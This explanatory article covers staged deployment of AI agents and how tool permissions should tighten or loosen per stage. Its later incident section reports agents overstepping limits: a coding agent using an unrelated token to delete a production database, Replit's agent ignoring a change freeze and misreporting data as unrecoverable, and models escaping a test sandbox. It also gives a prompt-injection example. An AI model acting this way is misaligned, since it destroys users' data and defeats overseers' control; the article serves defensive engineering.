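# Deployment stages for AI agents (local, CI, shadow, canary, production) and the tool permissions suited to each

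## Agents, tools and the five deployment stages

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Agents act through tools, which are operations that a developer makes available to the model, such as querying a database, making a payment or sending an email. A side effect is any change that a tool makes outside the agent's own run.

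Because an agent can take actions that change things, whoever releases a new version has to decide what it may touch before knowing how well it works. Teams commonly release it in stages. They first try the version on a developer's own machine (local), then in automated tests of every proposed change, on dedicated machines (continuous integration, or CI). Next they run it on real requests but block its actions from taking effect (shadow), then let it act on a small share of the work (canary), and finally give it all of the work (production).

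A shop that receives 20,000 refund requests a day might want an agent to handle them. The agent has tools to read an order, issue a refund, send an email and edit a customer record. Reading an order changes nothing. A wrong edit to a customer record is a nuisance, but a clerk can correct it. If the agent issues a wrong refund, the shop may have to ask the customer to return the money, and if it sends a wrong email, the shop cannot unsend it.

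### One tool call, from request to refund

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's application, the program around the model, sends the model her message, the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool with the fields it requires. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers building on Claude, explains that to use a tool, the model only produces a structured request, which other software runs.

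According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, such a request contains an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input. For the kettle, the model first requests the order-reading tool, with the order number as input. The application looks up the order in the shop's database and returns the result under the same identifier, which links it to the request. The order shows a price of £40. The model then requests the refund tool, with the order number and the amount as input.

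At this point no money has moved. The shop's application holds a short piece of structured text, and the refund happens only when the application calls the payment provider. The application then reports success to the model, which requests an email to the customer. After the application sends the email, the model ends the loop by replying in plain text instead of requesting another tool.

Staged deployment depends on the application handling each of the model's requests before it is executed. The application can carry out the request, refuse it, hold it until a member of staff approves, or record it and return an invented answer (an intercepted call). The model receives the result but not the code behind the tool. The shop therefore sets the agent's tool permissions outside the model, specifying which operation is allowed, on which records, with which credential, up to what amount and with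 whose approval.

Developers do not always control this interval. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and usually finishes the operation before the application receives anything. The refund agent's four tools all run in the shop's own code, which is more common. If a request lacks a required field and the application returns an error, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections, according to Anthropic, so a single complaint about a kettle can generate several refund requests.

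### How an agent differs from ordinary software

A conventional refund program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance: check the date, check the amount, pay. Testers can list the branches and try each one. They can't do this for the agent, because the model picks each step based on what it has read so far. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, points out that a minor error early in a run can cascade into a high-impact action. If the agent misreads the order for the broken kettle, the refund, the email and the edit to the customer record may all be wrong but consistent with one another.

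The same input can also lead to different actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all, and compared the runs in pairs using two scores. The first, for the sequence of tools, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from one. If one run of the refund agent reads the order, issues the refund and sends an email, and another skips the refund, one deletion separates them, the longer list has three steps, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second score compares the arguments, which are the values in the input fields. At each step, it is the number of field-and-value pairs that both runs share, as a fraction of all the pairs that appear in either.

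Across the models, stability scores averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Argument scores were lower on deliberately ambiguous tasks (0.52) than on the rest (0.72). Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign, because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. Variation in the tool sequence did predict success. Where a model's sequence was stable (0.90 or higher), 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent where it was not.

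This is only limited reassurance for the shop. Much of the harmless variation was in search wording, date formats and the phrasing of messages, but a refund amount is also an argument, and a change from £40 to £400 would not be harmless. The numbers are also probably dated, since the models are from 2024 and 2025. Yagubyan left the models' randomness setting at 1.0, the default for most providers, and used simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call, so live order data would add further variation.

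An agent's behaviour can also change when its code does not. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts: the model, the prompt, the persistent memory, the tools, the orchestration logic that runs the loop, and the constraints on it. A change to any of them can alter behaviour. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists the usual ways this happens without a visible change to the host application: the provider releases a new model, someone edits a prompt template, or the documents that the system consults change. For example, if the refund agent consults the shop's returns policy, rewriting that page may change the refunds it gives, but the code history will not show the edit.

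The direction of such effects is hard to predict. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that additions to a prompt moved measures such as output-format adherence and instruction following in different directions. Amazon Web Services' *Design principles* for agents justify staged rollouts on the grounds that, without them, a change to a prompt, tool or model can silently degrade production.

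A "version" of an agent therefore has to mean its whole configuration. A team that changes only the prompt has a new candidate (the version under trial) and should compare it with the incumbent (the version or human process now doing the work). Some agents rewrite their own prompts and memories from experience, so a new version can appear without anyone releasing it. Lonkar proposes that such changes pass a fresh audit and then a canary before they become permanent. The proposal is statistical, and Lonkar reports no trial on a real agent. It also rests on the premise, which needs no trial, that rollback (the return to an earlier version) restores the configuration but does not reverse actions already taken outside it.

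### Five stages, four questions

A stage is a setting in which a version of an agent runs. It is defined by where the inputs come from, which systems the agent can reach, who is affected, and what the agent may change. For the refund agent, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Where the inputs come from | Which systems the agent can reach | Who is affected | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
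| Local | Requests that the developer invents or has saved | Stand-ins for the four tools on the developer's machine | The developer | Test data on that machine |
| CI | A fixed set of test requests, repeated for every proposed change | Temporary test copies of the order, payment and email systems | The team waiting for the result | Test data that disappears after the run |
| Shadow | Copies of live customer requests | Live order records, for reading only | No customer, as long as the block on actions holds | Nothing outside the record of its own run |
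| Canary | A small share of live requests | The live order, payment, email and customer systems | The customers in that share | Real refunds, emails and records, within tight limits |
| Production | All live requests | The same live systems | Every customer who asks for a refund | Whatever its standing permissions allow |

The shadow and canary stages have nearly the same inputs and underlying systems, and differ mainly in the last two columns. A shadow candidate could process all 20,000 requests in a day without any customer noticing, while a canary handling 5 per cent of them would decide 1,000 real cases. "No customer" in the shadow row needs a qualification, because the candidate reads real people's orders and a leak of that data would harm them even if no refund went out.

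The table also separates stages from environments, which engineers often confuse. An environment is a set of machines, data stores and accounts. Shadow, canary and full production all run in the production environment, sometimes at the same time. For example, the current agent may handle 95 per cent of the refund requests while a canary agent handles the remaining 5 per cent and a shadow agent reads copies of all of them but may not change anything. A configuration setting of "production" does not distinguish these three stages, even though the shadow agent must never issue a refund.

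Long tasks make it hard to avoid running old and new versions of an agent at the same time. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic updated its Claude Research system, whose agents could be midway through a task when a new version was deployed. The team kept both versions running and gradually shifted traffic to the new one.

### Where the terms came from

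Canary release is named after the caged birds that miners carried underground, because gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the practice as slowly rolling out a change to a small subset of users before releasing it to everybody, and refers readers to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery*. By then the practice was already known as phased or incremental rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases* puts more weight on measurement. It describes a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation, in which engineers compare the part of the service that received the change with the rest, which serves as the control.

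Shadow running has several precursors. Facebook (2008) used a "dark launch" to prepare its chat service, which had to go from no users to 70 million practically overnight. To test whether the chat servers could bear the load, Facebook for a period had its ordinary pages connect to them, query who was online and simulate sending messages, with nothing visible on the page. *Dark Launching* (2020), also on Fowler's website, describes a use closer to shadow running, in which a team runs the old and the new code on the same request, compares the results and returns only one of them to the user. Google describes a related technique, traffic teeing, in which engineers copy live traffic to a system in the test environment and discard that system's responses.

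An agent in shadow needs a block at every tool call with a side effect. Discarding the response is mostly enough for a service that only returns a response, but the refund agent has usually paid out before it composes its final reply. If a team copied live requests to a candidate and discarded only the replies, the incumbent and the candidate could each refund the same customer. Google's chapter contains a similar warning that artificial test traffic on a billing system might contact credit card providers and trigger real charges.

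The vocabulary has since drifted. *Dark Launching* already objects to the use of "dark launching" to mean canary releases, and Microsoft's *Understand dark launching* applies the term to a feature that goes live for a small set of unaware users. The four questions are a safer guide than the label. Two similar-sounding terms are unrelated to deployment stages. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, and a "canary token" is a planted file or credential that raises an alarm when an intruder accesses it.

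### A published ordering

In a May 2026 survey, Qi and colleagues recommend a pipeline in which autonomy and stakes rise together. It starts with offline regression, which replays known failures, followed by simulation. Next, the agent works with emulated tools in a sandbox and undergoes red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack it. The last steps are shadow mode, a canary rollout and continuous monitoring. The survey lists six steps in its overview and seven in its detailed account, which separates the sandbox from red teaming. In terms of the five stages, everything before shadow mode belongs in CI or a similar test set-up, monitoring belongs to production, and no step covers local work on the developer's own machine.

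Their table of release gates is coarser. Tier 0 covers offline replay and allows no regressions on the most serious scenarios. Tier 1 covers simulation, sandbox and red teaming, with caps on catastrophic events (for example, 0.1 per cent) and on successful attacks. Tier 2, called "canary", covers both shadow mode and live deployment with limited traffic.

That last grouping makes sense as a way to sort stages by where their requests come from, since both use real ones, but it makes much less sense as a gate. The tier requires automatic rollback when the agent breaks a rule and suggests user feedback as a diagnostic, yet a shadow candidate handles no live work that it could be removed from, and no user has seen its output. A team that followed the table literally could treat a good week in shadow as having passed the same gate as a good week of issuing real refunds.

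Other writers treat shadow mode and canary as separate stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and error, lists the steps for deploying an automated controller: offline evaluation, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital copy of the system, shadow mode, limited canary, and full deployment. It classes shadow mode as passive because the production controller still acts, and it delays full deployment until the team has tested monitoring and rollback.

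These sequences agree fairly well, but they are advice. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on the engineering of agents and describe one explicit procedure for staged promotion, from replay through sandbox, canary and independent review to wider release. They note that its effectiveness has not been evaluated yet. Their nearest example from practice is the bank Nubank, which combined offline checks with progressive rollout in five customer-support deployments and transferred cases to human staff when the agent's confidence was low.

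## Why the right tool permissions depend on the stage

A shadow candidate and a canary may run the same code and request the same refund, but their tool permissions should differ so that only the canary can pay it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Permissions for an agent that moves money need to be described in more detail than "read" or "write".

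### The parts of a permission

Seven parts are enough to describe what the refund agent may do with its refund tool. The table gives invented but typical values for two stages.

| Part | Refund tool in CI | Refund tool in canary |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Create or delete refunds | Create refunds only |
| Resources | Invented orders in a temporary database | The order named in the customer's request |
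| Credential | A key to a test account that holds no money | A key to the live payment account, valid for refunds only |
| Network reach | Other programs on the test machine | The payment provider's live service |
| Amount and rate | No limit | £50 per refund, one refund per request |
| Approval | None | None up to £50; larger refunds go to the incumbent |
| Duration | Until the test run ends | Until the customer's request closes |

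The model is given the same tool name and input fields in CI and canary, but each stage allows an action that the other doesn't. The CI agent can delete refunds but cannot move any money, while the canary agent can pay real customers but cannot delete anything.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that checks each tool call before it runs. In its example permission for sending money from a bank account, the agent may write to the account's transfers if it declares one of two purposes, paying a bill or sending a payment, and already holds permission to check the balance. The permission lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The recipient must appear in a source that the policy lists as trusted, such as the user's own instruction. An account number that appears only in a document the agent has read does not qualify.

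An expiring credential limits how long an agent can act, but not how many calls it can make in that time. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance for agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, with further conditions on region, time of day and source network. If the shop's 20,000 daily requests are spread evenly, about 208 arrive every 15 minutes. An agent with a 15-minute credential and no limit on calls could issue about 200 wrong refunds before the credential expired.

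Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source program that connects agents to a PostgreSQL database, has separate modes for development and production. The unrestricted mode, which its documentation recommends for development, lets the agent read and change both the data and the database's structure. The restricted mode, for production, allows only reading and limits how long a query may run. One word in the start-up settings selects the mode. Bytebase's *Top Open Source Postgres MCP Servers*, a software vendor's comparison, reports that the program defaults to unrestricted access. A team that forgets the setting therefore lets its production agent change the data and the database's structure. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, under which a program has no access until someone grants it.

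### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, from the same 1975 tutorial, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent's job changes with the release stage. A shadow candidate has to show what it would do, which doesn't require permission to make payments. A canary needs that permission because the team wants to learn what happens when it makes them.

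*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers base an agent's permissions on its current task and context rather than on a lasting identity. It also recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any increase in permissions, so that an agent does not have broad access from the day it is deployed.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether the task needs them or not. Limiting that access is hard partly because a language model can perform many functions, so a developer can't list what it needs as they could for a conventional program with a known function. Deployment stages make this easier because a developer can rule out some permissions without predicting everything the agent will need. For example, the refund agent doesn't need a live payment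 key in a shadow run, whichever records it needs to handle a complaint.

Agents also tend to use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

People also give agents excess permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that users tire of approval prompts and tend to grant too much. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it reports an access error, without first checking whether it should have that access. This is especially dangerous in the shadow stage, where payments should be refused, because granting access would let an untested candidate make real payments in production.

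### From harm and evidence to permissions

There are four reasons to set permissions by stage. The first is that the harm from a wrong call depends on what the call can reach and whether anyone can undo it. If the agent deletes a customer record from a developer's throwaway database, the developer can rerun a script to restore it, but if the record was in the live database, the company has to find a backup and may lose whatever staff have added since that backup was made.

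These permissions don't depend on how capable the model is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can repair gaps in a company's data on its own. Its owners still deploy it with a human supervisor who approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt dependent data. The paper describes a stricter arrangement as equally workable: the same agent only recommends repairs, and people carry them out.

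Second, evidence about the candidate grows from stage to stage. After local runs and CI, the shop knows how the agent handles requests that staff chose. A day in shadow mode shows what it would do with up to 20,000 unselected live requests. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, predicts that shadow mode will expose missing data, fragile connections between systems and cases that the agent passes to staff unnecessarily. The canary stage then provides the first evidence of the real consequences of the agent's actions.

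This evidence applies only to the version and setting it came from. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, proposes basing promotion on the authority an agent has already exercised rather than on its model's capability, and revoking it when the evidence, interface or operating conditions change materially. If a shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, the new version should therefore not inherit the old version's limits.

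Third, at later stages the inputs are less trustworthy and the people watching have less time for each case. A developer working locally usually writes the request and can read every step. From shadow onwards, strangers write the requests, and someone complaining about a kettle may add a line claiming that a manager has approved a £900 refund. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that if the agent already holds the authority, an attacker only needs to redirect it and doesn't have to break through any check.

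At one minute per session, reviewing the canary's 1,000 daily requests takes about 17 hours of staff time, which two or three people can manage, while reviewing full production would take 333 hours. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across several systems without any one person approving each step, so a misconfigured permission may do more damage than one in an ordinary automated account.

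Finally, each stage answers a different question, and the agent should have only the permissions needed to answer it. CI tests whether a change has broken anything, including whether a refund reaches the ledger with the right amount, so the agent must be able to write to a ledger. In shadow, the team wants to know what the candidate would do with live requests while the incumbent handles them. A real refund from the candidate would alter the order the incumbent is reading and could pay the customer twice. A canary requires real refunds because it tests their consequences, such as whether the payment provider accepts them and whether customers write back to complain.

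An agent's permissions can shrink as well as grow as it moves through the stages. For example, an agent might be free to delete data in a throwaway local database, unable to delete anything in shadow, and able to delete again in canary, up to a cap.

Published schemes tend to show permissions either widening or narrowing as an agent approaches production, but not both. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for assessing agents in large companies, has five readiness levels that rise from a sandboxed agent with no state-changing tools to one that executes approved workflows. Postgres MCP Pro does the reverse, with full access in development and read-only access in production. The two conflict only if "permission" means which operations are allowed, regardless of what they can affect. An agent's power over the live business should rise with readiness, as in *CAGE-1*, but its range of operations can be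 widest where it can't reach anything real. If a team took *CAGE-1*'s lowest level to rule out even writes to test data, it would first see its agent change a record when a real customer was involved.

### Expected loss

A simple formula shows how much of the risk a team can control through permissions:

expected loss = N × p × L

Here N is the number of sessions in a period (a session is one customer's request), p is the chance that a session contains a wrongful action, and L is the loss from one such action. The formula assumes at most one wrongful action per session. A cap on refunds sets an upper limit on L, though most wrong refunds would cost less than the cap.

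Suppose an agent wrongly pays a refund in one of every 1,000 sessions. In a canary with 1,000 sessions a day and refunds capped at £50, the expected loss is at most 1,000 × 0.001 × £50, or £50 a day. In full production, with 20,000 sessions a day and refunds capped at £2,000, it is at most £40,000 a day. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but the maximum expected loss is 800 times larger because production has 20 times as many sessions and a cap 40 times as high.

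With a fake store on a developer's machine, L is zero, and so is the expected loss, whatever p is. The local stage therefore suits a candidate nobody knows anything about. To bring the expected loss in production back down to £50 a day while still allowing £2,000 refunds, the shop would need a p of about one in 800,000, or one wrongful refund in 40 days of full traffic. Lowering the refund cap is much easier than proving such a rate. Estimating p from observed sessions belongs to the canary stage.

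Requiring staff approval for larger payments can lower the expected loss in production. If the agent may pay up to £500 on its own and staff must approve anything larger, the expected loss is at most £10,000 a day, provided staff catch every wrong request above £500. If they approve every request without checking it, the expected loss returns to £40,000 a day.

The formula gives an average, which hides correlated failures. If a fault makes the canary wrong in every session on one day in 1,000 and in none on the other days, the average p is still 0.001 and the average loss is still £50 a day, but the shop loses £50,000 in one day. A bad edit to the returns policy could cause this, as could an injected instruction that customers copy from one another.

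A cap on each refund does not prevent such a day, so the shop also needs a cap on the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes session-wide ceilings that the agent cannot raise, including one on cumulative damage and one on the number of irreversible effects. But the refund agent handles only one complaint per session, so the dangerous total builds up across sessions, and the shop would need a counter that all sessions share. If genuine refunds in the canary usually come to £20,000 a day, a ceiling of £25,000 would stop refunds halfway through the bad day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limits on aggregate effects as one of the main gaps in existing systems.

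The value of L also assumes that an approved action happens only once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that retries, or resumes after a crash, can execute a single approval several times, each time with a fresh single-use credential. An approved £2,000 refund could then cost £4,000 or more. The system that issues the credentials can prevent this by keeping a lasting count of how often each approval has been executed.

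The calculation does not account for leaks of information the agent can read. Saltzer and Schroeder classed unauthorised release of information as a separate violation from unauthorised modification, and a refund cap limits only one kind of modification.

The risk of a permission depends on which others the agent has. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built software that checks a policy before deployment for cases where an agent could have access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. The refund agent's email tool is such a channel, so intercepting emails in shadow closes one route for leaks as well as sparing customers unwanted messages. In canary, the agent can read live orders and send real emails, so that route is open for the first time.

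### The refund agent's permissions, stage by stage

The next table applies the argument to all four tools. The limits are examples, and a shop with more expensive goods or fewer staff would choose different ones.

| Tool | Local | CI | Shadow | Canary (5% of requests) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Any order in a fake store | Any order in a fake store rebuilt for each run | Live orders, read-only | The live order named in the request | The live order named in the request |
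| Issue a refund | Any amount, in the fake store | Any amount, in the fake store | Intercepted: recorded and answered, but not paid | Real, up to £50 | Real, up to £500 alone and up to £2,000 with staff approval |
| Send an email | Saved to a file | Saved to a test mailbox | Intercepted | Real, only to the customer who wrote | Real, only to the customer who wrote |
| Edit a customer record | Any change, including deletion | Any change, including deletion | Intercepted | Real, with staff approval; at most 20 deletions a day | Contact details alone; deletions with staff approval |

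In the refund row, permissions go from unlimited to none and are then partly restored. In the top row, live reading begins in shadow, one stage before any live writing, and its scope is widest there because the candidate receives copies of all requests.

Some of the entries have precedents. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) recommends running shadow tests on copied traffic with writes strictly isolated, and holding payments until a second model checks them or a person approves them. Lonkar lists ways to narrow a canary besides its share of traffic, including the classes of tools enabled, the number of tool calls and the total budget. He thinks a traffic split may be enough for an agent that only reads, but that an agent that modifies records may belong in shadow or behind human approval instead. The canary follows that advice for record edits but not for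 small refunds, because the shop can calculate the cost of a wrong £50 refund in advance, while the harm from a wrong edit depends on who later relies on the record.

Some would reject the production column. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment, along with dismissing employees, among the uses that smaller companies should avoid. On that view, staff should approve every refund even in full production after a successful canary. The strength of the shop's case for allowing £500 without approval depends on its estimate of p and its daily ceiling.

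### The case for keeping stages alike

Software engineers have long had reason to distrust giving the candidate different permissions in each stage, because the team then tests one system and releases another. The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity*, part of a widely known set of rules for building web services, tells developers to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible, with the same type and version of every database and queue. It rejects lighter substitutes even behind an adapter, a layer of code meant to hide the differences, because tiny incompatibilities make code that passed its tests fail in production. O'Reilly's *Environment Parity* extends the complaint to permissions, listing differences in security rules and firewalls among the reasons teams come to fear deployment.

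The objection is stronger for agents than for web services. The model reads each result before choosing its next step, so if a substitute words its errors differently from the real payment service, the agent may act differently, even if all the shop's code works correctly.

A reasonable reply is to keep the tool's interface the same in every stage and change only what carries out the call. The model should see the same tool names, descriptions, input fields, and formats for results and errors, while the refund request goes to a fake store, a recorder or the live payment provider, depending on the stage. The Twelve-Factor App's *The Twelve Factors* supports this by telling developers to store configuration in the environment and to treat databases and similar services as attached resources, which lets the team point the same code at a different store. The parity rule doesn't require the agent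 to have the same permissions in every stage, and the shop can satisfy it in full for the order database by running the same version with invented orders.

The team must then test refusals separately. A candidate tested only against a fake store that accepts every request will first encounter the £50 limit in canary, while a real customer waits. CI should therefore include requests that exceed the limit and requests that are waiting for approval. The tests should record whether the block held and what the agent did next.

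*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model attempts from what software blocks. The researchers gave six models 13 office tasks, one of which called for a refund above a $500 limit enforced by software outside the model. In another, a user who had received ordinary support claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some user accounts. With every tool available, the agents behaved safely in 58.3 per cent of 60 runs, meaning that they deleted nothing and either refused the request or passed it on. When the session's permissions excluded the administrator's tools, all 60 runs were safe. Across the study, the software blocked every forbidden call that reached it, although some runs failed for other reasons, such as a model never finding the right tools. The researchers work for the company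 that sells the system, and they tested a simulation of its authorisation layer, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the product blocks calls in live use. A single pass rate is still misleading, because a model that never attempts a forbidden call can receive the same score as one that the software stops.

In a shadow run, the recorder invents the reply to each intercepted call, so it may report a successful refund where the real provider would have declined it. Everything the agent does afterwards follows from that report, and agents are poor at noticing such errors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which agents' recovery suffered most when tools returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code, because the agents trusted it. A shadow run is therefore good evidence up to the first intercepted call and weaker evidence after it.

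Enforcing permissions can also change the system under test. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's scheme, each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent with each refused call. By default, the software removes an agent's write access after two consecutive refusals and isolates the agent after a third. A refund agent that often retries calls would look harmless in a local store that never refuses anything, but could get itself isolated in canary within one conversation.

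The largest gap is between canary and production. A canary with a £50 cap gives no evidence of how the agent handles £400 refunds, yet the production column allows them without approval. Customers who claim £400 may write differently and attach more documents, and more of them may be fraudsters. The shop can narrow the gap by raising the cap in steps, each with its own canary, and by having staff approve the larger refunds until it has seen enough of them. It cannot close the gap beforehand, because it can fully test the permission to pay £400 only by letting the agent pay that amount.

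## How the boundary between stages is enforced, and how it has failed

A table of permissions restrains an agent only if something outside the model enforces it. Suppose the shop instructs the shadow candidate in its system prompt not to pay refunds, and sets a configuration value to "shadow", but leaves the live payment key in the program. This boundary is only stated, so the customer gets the money if the model ignores the instruction or the shop's code reads the wrong setting. If the boundary is enforced, the program has no key that the payment provider accepts, so the provider refuses the request whatever the model does.

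Labels can also mislead. Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps, warns users in *Development and production databases* about a workspace variable that reads "production". The variable describes Replit's own platform, while the workspace uses the development database. Apps connect to both databases through a variable with the same name but a different value in each environment. An agent that infers its stage from such names could mistake development for production, or the reverse.

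Warnings are also stated boundaries, and Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) explains why they fail with tools that change a database's structure. When a warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task adds that option. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables, because the project's settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check. Madden works for Prisma, which makes one of these tools, and he is promoting its new version, though much of his criticism is of Prisma's own earlier versions.

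### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes. Railway, a hosting company, hosted both staging and production. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

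The agent found a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove its authority, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for operations across the whole account. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's software did so without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and, as far as he could see, also removed the backups.

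When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the boundary clearly failed, because the agent's token worked everywhere even though its task was in staging. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the services that agents call.

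Reports of the damage conflict, mostly because Crane's post drew millions of views and was written before the recovery. He wrote it more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane was rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

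On the Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored 30 minutes after they made contact. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the customer is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the data as recovered "apparently in full". PocketOS therefore went about two days without its most recent three months of records, but seems to have lost none of them permanently.

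Crane had read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He does not specify whether the recovery used the backups or the off-site copies, so other Railway customers cannot conclude from this case that their ordinary backups would have survived.

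Crane also claims that every Railway token has complete authority. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped, because these limits control where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains presumably has to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane proposes limiting tokens by operation as well, which would have allowed a token to manage domains but not delete volumes.

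After PocketOS's accident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion requested directly by a program, as they already had for deletions made through its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's scope. Railway already knew that direct requests had no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports having deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the accident, and a Railway employee replies that the request deletes immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated.

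### Production databases mistaken for test databases

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Replit's agent deleted a live database without needing to find a token. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using the agent to build an app, and the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters. It had also assumed that the preview and live versions of the app used separate databases, but they shared one. The agent then claimed that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back.

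Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in posts reproduced by SFist (2025) that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation began as a beta and should reach all users within weeks. Some older apps kept sharing a database with copies made from them until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. Replit still warns in its documentation that an old app may use one database for both development and production.

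Replit's agent can now create and change tables in the development database, but it reads production through a replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes. Publishing an app still applies structural changes from the development database to production, and those can include deleted columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so the protection at this step depends on the user reading the flagged changes.

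Separate databases do not help much if the agent has the addresses of both. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database on 28 July 2026 while repairing the structure of a personal project. The developer had given the agent access to production. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure using a second, disposable database, which Prisma calls a "shadow database" (unrelated to shadow deployment). The agent gave the production address as the address of the disposable database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

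The evidence for this case is the developer's own account, which began as an angry Reddit post about losing everything within ten minutes. Madden's description of older Prisma versions makes the account credible. Those versions erase the disposable database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because it is meant to be erased, and Prisma can only warn users in its documentation not to enter the same address twice. Users of hosted databases, such as this developer, often have to enter the address by hand. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

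Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one did not need to look for a credential, because the developer had granted it access. It ran a command that can erase a database as part of its normal operation. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent was allowed to run that command would have approved it. The mistake was in one argument, and Yagubyan found that kind of variation between runs to be mostly harmless.

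### Test environments with a way out

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, usually in closed networks with invented targets. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left such an environment. OpenAI had enforced the boundary with software. According to Fortune (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in that software to get out, then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

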